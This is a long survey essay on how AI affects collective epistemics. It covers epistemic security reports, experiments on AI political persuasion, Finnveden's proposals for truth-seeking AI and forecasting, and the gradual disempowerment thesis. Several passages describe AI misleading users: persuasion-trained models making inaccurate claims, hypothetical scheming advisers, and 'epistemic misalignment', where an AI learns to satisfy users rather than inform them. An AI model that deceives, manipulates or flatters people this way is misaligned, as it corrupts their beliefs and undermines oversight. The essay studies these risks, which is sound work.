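# AI, Collective Epistemics and Epistemic Security in AI Safety and Longtermist Writing

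## Epistemic security: the 2020 Turing Institute report and early writing on AI persuasion

Collective epistemics is how well a group or society forms, shares, checks and corrects its beliefs. Courts, newspapers, laboratories and gossip all affect it, as do AI systems that answer questions, write text and choose what people see. Since about 2020, writers on AI safety and longtermism have debated whether AI will make societies better or worse at working out what is true and what matters. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

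Their interest comes largely from thinking about catastrophes. Several have worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies and works to reduce risks of human extinction or civilisational collapse (Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*). A pandemic may require millions of people to change their behaviour within weeks, and they are unlikely to do so if they disagree about whether the danger exists. A society that cannot agree on basic facts is therefore poorly prepared to survive a catastrophe, whatever its technology.

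Writers on AI and collective epistemics differ in their concerns and proposed remedies. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues treat the problem as one of security. Lukas Finnveden wants to use AI to improve human reasoning. Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose their influence over culture, as well as over the economy and the state. Wei Dai doubts that humans or machines yet know how to get philosophical questions right.

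Epistemic autonomy, another recurring idea in this writing, is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust. It does not require checking everything personally, which nobody can do. A patient keeps it when following the advice of a doctor they chose for good reasons, but loses it if they believe whoever spoke last, even if that speaker happened to be right. A population without this autonomy could still hold mostly true beliefs, for example by believing whatever one accurate machine printed, but it would have little chance of noticing if the machine went wrong.

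### The 2020 report

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out the security view in a book-length report, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, which the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published that October. They define epistemic security as a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information.

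CSER worked on the project with the Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK's defence ministry. According to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, organisers from CSER and Dstl brought in professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response, and together they wrote six hypothetical crises: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, the group identified the actors, looked for weak points in the flow of information and considered what might help. They also drew maps, including one of the health crisis that shows people working to cause harm in red, those trying to contain the crisis in blue, the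 public and other affected groups in green, and places where intervention could help in yellow.

Four kinds of weakness kept recurring, and *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* lists them as follows:

- Adversaries, and "blunderers" who do damage without meaning to, can interfere with a society's decisions more easily than in the past.
- Information is abundant and attention is scarce, so essential messages miss the people who need them. Publishers compete for that attention, and in this attention economy they trade some truth for a better hook.
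- Insular communities that reject any challenge to their views form quickly and last. Strong group identity then drives groups further apart.
- Technologies that write or select information, such as language systems and recommendation algorithms, make it harder to judge whether a particular source deserves trust.

Most of these problems would arise even if nobody lied, so the report avoids listing threats with a fix for each. The weaknesses interact, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, an official seal for reliable news outlets might help busy readers but also convince an insular community that the outlets are no longer independent.

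The report makes seven recommendations. Some aim to discourage the spread of falsehoods, help people recognise trustworthy sources, and "signal boost" reliable information asymmetrically, since a method that anyone could use to amplify any message would give reliable information no advantage. Finnveden later looks for a similar asymmetry in AI persuasion. The other recommendations would help a government anticipate threats through monitoring, systems maps, exercises in which a team plays the adversary, standing relationships with advisers, and funding for research groups. CSER's examples are blunter than the recommendations and include penalties for knowingly spreading false or misleading information, fines for outlets that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for "epistemically responsible" sources.

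### From 2020 to 2026

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that societies need a rising level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to their crises. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) A society could therefore fall below the level it needs even if its epistemic security held steady or improved somewhat. Because the argument does not depend on epistemic security getting worse, it answers the objection that rumours and propaganda are ancient and societies have coped with them.

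This is a better argument than the usual complaint about a post-truth age, because it would still hold if people were no more gullible than they used to be. But it assumes that crises increasingly require public coordination, which is not true of every crisis. Developing a vaccine faster, for instance, reduces the coordination needed. E and T also have no agreed units, so nobody can say how close a given country is to the line.

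By 2026 Seger was at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, and had returned to the scenario method with the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines epistemic security more broadly than in 2020, as a society's collective ability to produce and deal in reliable and trustworthy information. The earlier recommendations mostly called for methods and research capacity, but the new project names seven areas for the British government to act on: local and regional news, media literacy, proof of where content and data came from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government preparedness (Seger, 2026, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*). AI now has its own heading and its own scenario, in which corrupted digital records and unverifiable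 evidence bring down the legal system. CETaS went further in February 2026 and pressed ministers for a crisis response strategy specific to AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

Seger argues in the method's favour that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, gives this some support. It recounts a 2018 scenario in which a pandemic brought speculation about its origin, a flood of disinformation and extra strain on health services. Anticipating the dispute over the origin is more impressive than anticipating a pandemic, since pandemics were on most planners' lists in 2018 and a group that writes half a dozen crisis scenarios will see one come true sooner or later.

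### A bank run, step by step

The 2026 project brought 30 experts from industry, academia and government together in September 2025 to work through four scenarios. In the one that Seger tells at most length, the British financial system comes close to collapse:

1. Hostile states wear down confidence in British banks over time, with troll accounts, targeted disinformation and reporting that exaggerates but has some basis.
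2. Small thefts from bank accounts come to light. The thefts are real. Commentators present them as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurance stops working.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes (AI-made video or audio) of financial figures whom people trust.
4. Customers rush to withdraw and transfer money, and the banks' digital systems buckle under the load.
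5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes the rescue as confirmation that the system is failing.

Seger cites as a precedent the false rumours about Metro Bank that spread on WhatsApp in 2019. Customers withdrew money although the bank was solvent, and the rumours were more credible because its share price really had fallen. In another case, a deepfake of the consumer-finance journalist Martin Lewis helped persuade one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. Seger also notes that only 43% of Britons believe the government is trustworthy.

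Precedents for each of the five steps do not establish how likely the whole sequence is. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the sequence would have about a 3% chance of happening. A workshop can show where an intervention would interrupt the sequence, but it cannot determine the true probability, which could be well above or below 3%.

The scenario also shows how epistemic security differs from large-scale fact-checking. A fact-checker would have to mark both the thefts and the Treasury rescue as true, because the damage comes from what people infer and whom they stop believing. Rebuttals are also hard to time. Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a dissertation on how states defend against information warfare, notes research showing that rebutting a false story too early spreads it, while waiting too long makes it impossible to dislodge. GFMD's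 *Epistemic security*, a guide for supporters of independent media, distinguishes "information integrity", which concerns the quality of content, from epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the system by which a society knows things.

Cybersecurity is different again, because it protects computers, networks and data from intruders. It would help here by preventing the thefts, but it would not have helped Metro Bank, where customers passed on the rumour themselves. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* gives a smaller example that involved no hacking or planning. In London in 2017, two men shouted at each other on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and a crowd already nervous about terrorism stampeded.

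### AI persuasion, in theory and then in experiments

In the 2020 list of threats, AI mostly makes sources harder to judge. Other writers were already worried about a more direct threat from AI that is very good at changing minds. Wei Dai had imagined systems that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for it. Kokotajlo (2020) took up the idea in *Persuasion Tools* and asked whether such tools would improve faster than the defences against them. He expected the tools to improve slowly and gradually, defences to improve too, and on balance "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

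A year later Beth Barnes, who went on to found the AI evaluation group METR, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) for treating persuasion as somewhat distinct from the standard fear of an AI that seeks power for itself. She was unsure whether it was a separate threat, an instance of the general difficulty of aligning AI with human wishes, or a background change in how the world works. She suspected that the larger danger was a partial success, in which developers solve alignment in some narrow sense and the AI does what its users ask, but people are still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasive technology from doing harm.

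Both essays came out before ChatGPT and discussed tools that hardly existed. The way AI persuades people has since become easier to describe. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point to training on vast amounts of human writing, followed by deliberate training to produce particular reactions in users. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, add that a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, answers in real time and adapts to cues in the conversation.

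In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less than many had feared. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changes to its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of those claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

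*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), is the better source for the size of the effect on voters. They had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is a large effect compared with that of political advertising. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. Here too the models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

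These findings fit the 2020 account of the attention economy well. Developers who optimise for persuasion seem to lose some accuracy, as publishers do when they optimise for clicks. The results may not apply directly to elections, though. Participants had agreed to sit through a conversation that most people would scroll past on their phones, so scarce attention protects people a little. The models are also old, and a newer one might persuade as well without the errors.

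Manipulation with small effects can also do harm by weakening trust. Buzzell cites the philosopher Regina Rini's argument that Russia's interference in the 2016 US election served Russian interests better because people could discover it. Voters who know that somebody is trying to manipulate them have a reason to doubt honest sources too. Seger similarly writes that claims that a video was a deepfake helped to justify a coup attempt in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

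### Does "security" invite the state to police belief?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, draw on securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations. It holds that naming a threat to the survival of something people value makes exceptional measures seem legitimate. They mainly criticise a proposal to extend security thinking to all of humanity, but they mention Seger's work on knowledge as part of the same trend. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are only conditions under which harm might later occur. A policy of securing against risks therefore has no obvious limit. For knowledge, the worry is that almost any unpopular belief could hamper the response to some future emergency, and the government that decides which beliefs do so has a stake in the decision.

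Buzzell also raises the liberal objection that nobody knows in advance which views will prove correct. Buzzell's practical objection is that the effects of hostile propaganda look much like ordinary scepticism and disagreement, so a state that suppresses the propaganda may also suppress the scepticism. When the US government announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 to advise its agencies, critics attacked the very concept of disinformation as partisan. The government paused the board within weeks and later closed it.

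Buzzell replies by changing the question from "what is disinformation?" to "what is a healthy information environment?", using pollution policy as the model. A government can address the causes of pollution without ruling on each contaminated bottle, and it can likewise examine who owns media systems, how platforms work and why trust has failed without ruling on each claim. Officials would then not have to judge individual beliefs, but the state's role would not be small, and Buzzell accepts that addressing root causes may involve more interference than filtering does. Somebody also has to define "healthy", which Buzzell would leave to continuing public argument.

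The objection applies directly to the fines and penalties that CSER offered as examples in 2020, and the involvement of a defence laboratory probably did not reassure people who hold it. It is much weaker against the 2026 list. Money for local newspapers and signatures that show where a video came from do not require a minister to decide what is true. Crisis protocols for platforms might, depending on who can declare a crisis. Seger also discussed the possible harms of treating knowledge as a security matter in an interview with Undheim in *Epistemic Security* (2024).

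### If the AI is accurate but nobody can tell

Even if some AI systems come to answer factual questions almost perfectly, their answers won't help people who ignore them. Seger opens her 2022 article with a text message that warns of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest city. The warning may be entirely accurate, but the recipient's first thought is that it could well be fake.

Suppose a resident consults two AI systems that look alike. One is right 99% of the time, and an adversary has rigged the other to always give the wrong answer. One tells the resident to evacuate and the other says to stay. If the resident began undecided and has no idea which system is which, the odds that evacuating is right are still even after hearing both, because this conflicting advice is equally likely whether the resident should leave or stay. Improving the reliable system from 99% to 99.9% doesn't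 change those odds. Accuracy helps only once the resident has some evidence about which system is reliable.

Without such evidence, people use shortcuts. Seger describes two common ones: believing what many others seem to believe, and believing what those close to us believe. Bots can easily exploit the first by making a belief look popular. Someone who chooses the accurate system through these shortcuts has true beliefs by luck and has not exercised much epistemic autonomy.

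The 2020 report's reasoning suggests that even if AI were accurate, people would lack good ways to recognise that it was. Digital signatures help only in part, since they prove who sent a message, not whether the sender is right. A track record is better where answers can be checked independently, for example against the outcome of a forecast event. But a track record takes time to build, so it has to be in place before an emergency, and a good reputation can outlast the performance that earned it (Finnveden's worry about trust lock-in). A public certificate would be quicker, but it would work only for people who already trust the issuer, and the insular communities that Seger and colleagues described in 2020 are the least likely to have that trust.

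## AI as an aid to finding the truth: Lukas Finnveden's case and proposals

Lukas Finnveden writes about AI for epistemics, which is work to make AI systems and tools help people reach true and well-considered beliefs. He wants people to start building track records now, because they have to exist before an emergency. He made this case in *Project ideas* (January 2024), part of a series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. He credits many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, who has long written about the effects of advanced AI, and repeats the credit in a second essay that August.

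Finnveden thinks people could become far more confident that an AI is trying to find and report the truth than they can be about a typical human, though in some cases only after significant progress on alignment. People who want to know whether a treaty would hold, for example, must usually rely on investigators whose careers, employers and politics may bias them. AI would also make investigation cheap. Societies can already converge on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and cheap research could produce such evidence on harder questions. Researchers can also control what an AI has seen, so they can withhold the answer to a question, let the AI try several methods, and run the test again. This is hard to do with people, who may have learned the answer from the news. Such tests would show whether a system reports honestly and which habits of reasoning tend to give right answers.

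AI could also make beliefs worse. A system with more practice at conversation than any human could become much better than people at persuasion, and beliefs would then depend less on the truth and more on the wishes of whoever controls the AI. People will probably let AI assistants filter what reaches them, partly as protection against such persuasion. But some will ask their assistants to block arguments for views they now find reprehensible, and will never find out if one of those views is correct. Communities may press their members to do the same. Groups have also so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If people can hand every decision to an AI, they can keep their power even as their own beliefs become less accurate. Finnveden doesn't know how much this pressure toward accuracy mattered in the past, but he finds it hard to rule out that it mattered a lot.

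### Why start now?

Finnveden takes seriously the argument for leaving these problems to later, better AI, but points out that AI may become able to cause a problem before it can help anyone analyse it.

His main example is an AI takeover. Very few people want one, so he expects most of the risk to come from people who underestimate a real danger. In the August essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he calls these "unforced errors" and puts a number on them: if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. (Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

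This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that a takeover would come mainly from ignorance. A company that sees the danger but expects its rivals to keep going may do the same, and better forecasts alone would not stop it. Finnveden also hopes that AI could help design treaties and monitoring systems, which would be more useful in that case.

Finnveden also thinks early choices may be hard to reverse. People with poor judgement are bad at recognising better methods, so a society that reasons badly may stay that way. An institution that earns a reputation first may keep its advantage over better rivals.

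Finnveden's most original argument for haste is that people are still behind what he calls a veil of ignorance, because they don't yet know which side of a controversy an AI method will support. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Two parties that disagree about immigration might both agree today to give weight to a well-tested AI analysis, since each expects a good method to support its position. Once the analysis is published, the losing party has a reason to deny that the method works.

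In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes two AI forecasts that he did not accept, although the method had impressed him before he saw them. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put a lot of money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question lay outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, since AI experts have beaten expert forecasters on the course of AI before.

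Another weakness of the veil is that people who commit to a method before seeing its results are bound by it even if it is biased, so they need good tests of the method first.

### Producing knowledge and communicating it

In the August essay, Finnveden distinguishes AI as a producer of knowledge from AI as a communicator. An AI that discovers a vaccine's side effect is producing knowledge, and a chatbot that explains the side effect to a worried parent is communicating it. For producers, he wants open methods, very little censorship of results, and as many groups as possible to have a technically capable institution they trust that can check the methods. For communicators, he wants developers to publish the rules their AI follows and outsiders to measure how truthful it is. He is wary of a law against blatant AI falsehoods, which could do good if enforced fairly but could also be used to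 push political agendas.

He also wants AI to improve faster at some things than at others, and draws three contrasts:

- Asymmetric persuasion is how much better an AI is at persuading people of true claims than of false ones.
- Understanding the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) contrasts with building new technology (coding, biological research, robots). Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that it is safer for understanding to come first.
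- Aligned capabilities are the knowledge that developers can put to use for their own goals, as opposed to knowledge the AI can use for its goals. An AI trained to predict share prices might develop excellent theories about the economy, while its developers see only the predicted prices.

Even with asymmetric persuasion, the share of true beliefs an AI creates depends on how many of its claims are true. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI convinces 60% of listeners when its claim is true and 50% when it is false, and that it makes 100 claims, each to a different listener with no prior view. If 80 of the claims are true, it creates 48 true beliefs and 10 false ones, so about 83% of the beliefs it creates are true. If only 30 are true, it creates 18 true beliefs and 35 false ones, so about 34% are true.

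The AI's advantage with true claims is the same in both cases, but it is too small to make up for a speaker who mostly says false things. Even if listeners believed every true claim, the second AI would create 30 true beliefs and 35 false ones, so listeners need help rejecting falsehoods. If its success rate with true claims stayed at 60%, its success rate with false claims would have to drop from 50% to about 26% to reach an even split.

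Finnveden favours several kinds of research that might provide it. In one proposal, from Tom Davidson, researchers would train AI systems to manipulate people, study the techniques they use, and then train other systems to point out arguments that persuade equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Another approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people check the work of AI more capable than they are. If an AI has to break its argument into pieces that people can spot-check, they can be more sceptical of anything it asserts without support.

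Finnveden noted in 2024 that in one published test, models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. That is encouraging, but in the 2025 experiments, training models for persuasion somewhat reduced their accuracy. In the example, a developer who trains an AI this way may push it from 80 true claims towards 30, and a modest persuasive advantage for true claims would not make up for that loss.

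### Forecasting as a laboratory

Unlike most hard questions, forecasting questions have ground truth, an independent way to find out whether an answer was right. Finnveden's plan for forecasting depends on how far ahead the forecast is.

For short-term forecasts, one AI would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would predict the answers, and others would read the paper the next day and score the predictions. This would produce so much data that AI systems could learn rules of thumb too subtle for anyone to put into words.

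Forecasts one to twelve months ahead give too little data for that. Researchers would instead tell different systems to use different strategies, check that they used them, and teach the strategies that did best. The systems could also consult the short-range forecasts, whose reliability would be known from their scores.

Questions that take more than a year to resolve don't produce results in time for training, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. Finnveden would use the medium-range questions to learn how to do this. The lessons have to be understandable to people. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" could carry over to a twenty-year forecast. If a 100,000-word prompt happened to score well, nobody could say whether it would keep working over that range. He also wants a team to make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether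 the people they advise notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, everyone should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about long-range questions too.

Long-range forecasting is the least secure part of the plan, because reasoning that works over six months may fail over twenty years. As a partial solution, Finnveden suggests training a capable model only on old data, perhaps leaving out the last 3, 30 or even 300 years, and testing it on what happened next. Even leaving out just three years is difficult, because websites update old articles and the updates reveal later events.

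By late 2026, AI systems forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026.

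On ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record), several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the humans by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark compares newer AI systems with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for the autumn. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. None of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters,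 demonstrably beat that price. Two forecasters could therefore tie on these questions without either adding much to the information already in the market price.

Neither criticism touches the Metaculus result, where the professionals were competing that same summer. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup that August. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes one.)

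Forecasts have also become cheap, as Finnveden expected. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts could all be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check them against the outcome until 2040.

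Finnveden most wants advice about AI and about what would happen if someone adopted a given policy, but AI forecasters are weak in both areas. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on these questions. Progress in AI is even harder to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, during the year, but AI solved one within months.

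### The projects, and what people have built

One of Finnveden's favourite projects is an organisation that would use the best available AI to investigate important questions. His model is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research in enough detail for others to check. He would also like a non-partisan government agency to do the same for policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office. The United States set up that agency in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on figures from an office under the president. An AI agency would similarly make governments less dependent on advice from AI companies or one party's appointees. This project relies most on the veil of ignorance, since politicians would have to accept the agency before it contradicted them.

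Independent evaluators would measure an AI's truthfulness. They could count its clearly false statements and check whether it contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. They could also test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI, which might catch a system that misleads without stating anything false.

Finnveden is less sure what to propose about paid persuasion. He suggests rules for AI that talks to voters on behalf of a political campaign, such as requiring it to cite a source for every claim or to present the same positions to every listener. He thinks it would plausibly be good if such rules made campaign bots too dull to use. He also considers a ban on paying a company to change what its chatbot tells people.

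Forecasting tools are the furthest along. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the reasoning behind the AI forecasts. Publishing the reasoning matters if the forecasts are to change anyone's mind. According to *The near-term potential of AI forecasting*, the reasoning has to be good enough to persuade people who have staked a lot, even their identity, on the opposite answer.

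Other, rougher tools came from a hackathon on AI for epistemics held by Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools. In roughly eight hours, about 40 people built tools including a browser extension that turns news stories into forecasting questions, a tool that highlights the sentences in an article that its commenters dispute, and a detector for fraudulent or badly flawed research. The detector won a share of the prize money. A reader later ran an academic paper through it, and it gave a 90% retraction score while rating most of the paper as fine. At the start of the event, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit had asked how anyone would know that a tool improved people's thinking and was not just fun to play with. The hackathon was too short to answer that question, which applies to the whole field.

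Another objection is that charities need not fund this work because AI companies already want their models to be accurate. Finnveden largely accepts this for general abilities. He cites the "bitter lesson" that AI methods exploiting more computing power tend to overtake those that build in human knowledge, and he advises people to avoid work that industry will do better. Events have since supported his advice. Alexander puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a charity that built a specialised forecaster would soon lose its lead.

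The remaining work has less commercial appeal or is time-sensitive. One example is experiments on which arguments mislead people. Researchers can test an AI trained on old data against past events at any time, but people already know what happened over the last ten years, so a study of how people forecast with AI help has to start early and wait for the results.

### When a tool wins trust it does not deserve

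Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden returned to the subject in April 2026, in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. By then AI was doing a growing share of research and software development, and they expected that anyone with enough computing power would soon be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. The hard parts would then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools track the truth where nobody can easily check.

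They call failure on that last point epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it. It is most likely where ground truth is missing. Suppose a company trains an AI to clarify difficult concepts and rewards it whenever users find the result helpful. Users can't easily tell an explanation that clarifies from one that merely satisfies, so the training may produce an AI that is very good at satisfying them. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the AI seeking power. The stakes could still be high. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden imagine people handing the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreating ones that are. Wei Dai has the same concern about philosophy.

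Trust lock-in occurs when people keep relying on a tool that does not deserve their trust because their reliance sustains itself. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre early tool can stay dominant, especially if its output praises it and disparages its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also build a supposedly neutral fact-checker to exploit this. Automation makes such a tool easier to build because anyone can buy computing power, whereas a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of.

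This seems to count against Finnveden's own advice to build early and win a reputation. He and Cotton-Barratt reply that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who held back. That is reasonable, but a developer who was sincerely mistaken about a tool's quality would find the same argument just as convincing, so it can't replace outside checks.

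They propose auditing how tools work and behave, and keeping records that could settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Organisations with good incentives but little money could concentrate on evaluation, which may cost less than building tools. Finnveden's August 2024 essay has a good answer for people who distrust the auditor. Groups with different politics could each verify the methods, or train their own truth-seeking AI systems, and see whether the results converge.

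Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry somewhat less about epistemic dependency, in which people who rely on AI gradually lose their ability to reason critically. This loss would make the other two problems worse, because people would be less able to notice when a tool they trust is wrong.

### What an accurate AI would leave unsolved

If every AI system gave accurate answers, the harm from persuasion would shrink the most of the three that Finnveden listed in January 2024. In the invented example, all 100 claims would be true, so the AI would create no false beliefs directly, however persuasive it was. It could still mislead people by choosing which facts to present. A hostile state's chatbot might describe every real theft from British bank accounts without ever mentioning how rare such thefts are.

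Filters that lock in people's views would work almost as well even if assistants answered questions accurately. A user who has told an assistant to block arguments for some position will not hear them. A more capable assistant might do more damage, because it would be better at recognising the arguments most likely to change the user's mind.

The incentive to reason well would weaken further, because people lose less by reasoning badly when the AI is more reliable. That may be acceptable for factual questions, just as most people have given up long division. Ethics is more worrying because, as Finnveden points out, a person who has deliberated badly about morality may no longer share the standards by which others would judge the deliberation bad, and they can't be corrected by a forecast turning out wrong.

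## Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose influence over culture and belief

Finnveden worries that people who can hand decisions to AI will keep their power while their own reasoning gets worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people may lose that power too. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. It doesn't require any AI to plot against people. Companies, governments and individuals each hand work to AI because it helps them, and together those choices leave people unable to steer society.

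The paper uses "alignment" for how far any system, including a market or a government, gives people what they want. Its argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Large social systems currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
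3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in another worse.
6. Conclusion: if several systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

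Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, for example, so a government that needs them has to take that into account whether or not it holds elections. In a follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit attributes most of civilisation's alignment to humans being useful to the systems they live in.

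People earn wages by working and spend them on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and firms have less reason to make what former workers need. States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits might do the same.

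### How culture could drift

Kulveit and colleagues define culture to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They draw on cultural evolution theory, which treats ideas and customs as variants that spread when people copy them.

Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes helped the community that used it, so it tended to spread. Harmful ideas also spread, through coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses, but their dependence on people limited the damage. A creed that killed all its followers could not last. A community ruined by its own ideas tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the ideas disappeared with it. This safeguard was unreliable and allowed plenty of cruelty.

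AI could let culture develop without human participation. Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create the works and decide which ones to pass on. AI can create a story, recommend it and summarise it for someone else, and another AI can learn from the result. Cultural selection would then favour ideas that AI systems easily understand and transmit, or that benefit those systems. Human writers might adapt to AI readers, as many already adapt to recommendation algorithms.

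The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then take on a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI to another through public text. It is weaker evidence that culture is escaping human selection, because people mostly spread the pattern themselves, and companies now usually modify their products to keep it out.

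Speed is a separate danger that would remain even if AI selected only for what people like. Societies take years to develop what the paper calls cultural antibodies, such as wariness of spam. AI could try out conspiracy theories or absolutist moralities much faster than people learn to resist them. Suppose two accounts of the good life start out equally common, but one is copied 5% more than the other in each round. After 50 rounds, it is more than 11 times as common. That would take 1,250 years if each round lasted a human generation of 25 years, but only about seven weeks if each round lasted a day.

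Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, human culture flourishes but matters less and less. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute case, people can no longer understand or benefit from most of culture, or they become a resource in ideological battles between AI systems. An ideology hostile to humans could then survive without human believers.

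### Why accuracy is not enough

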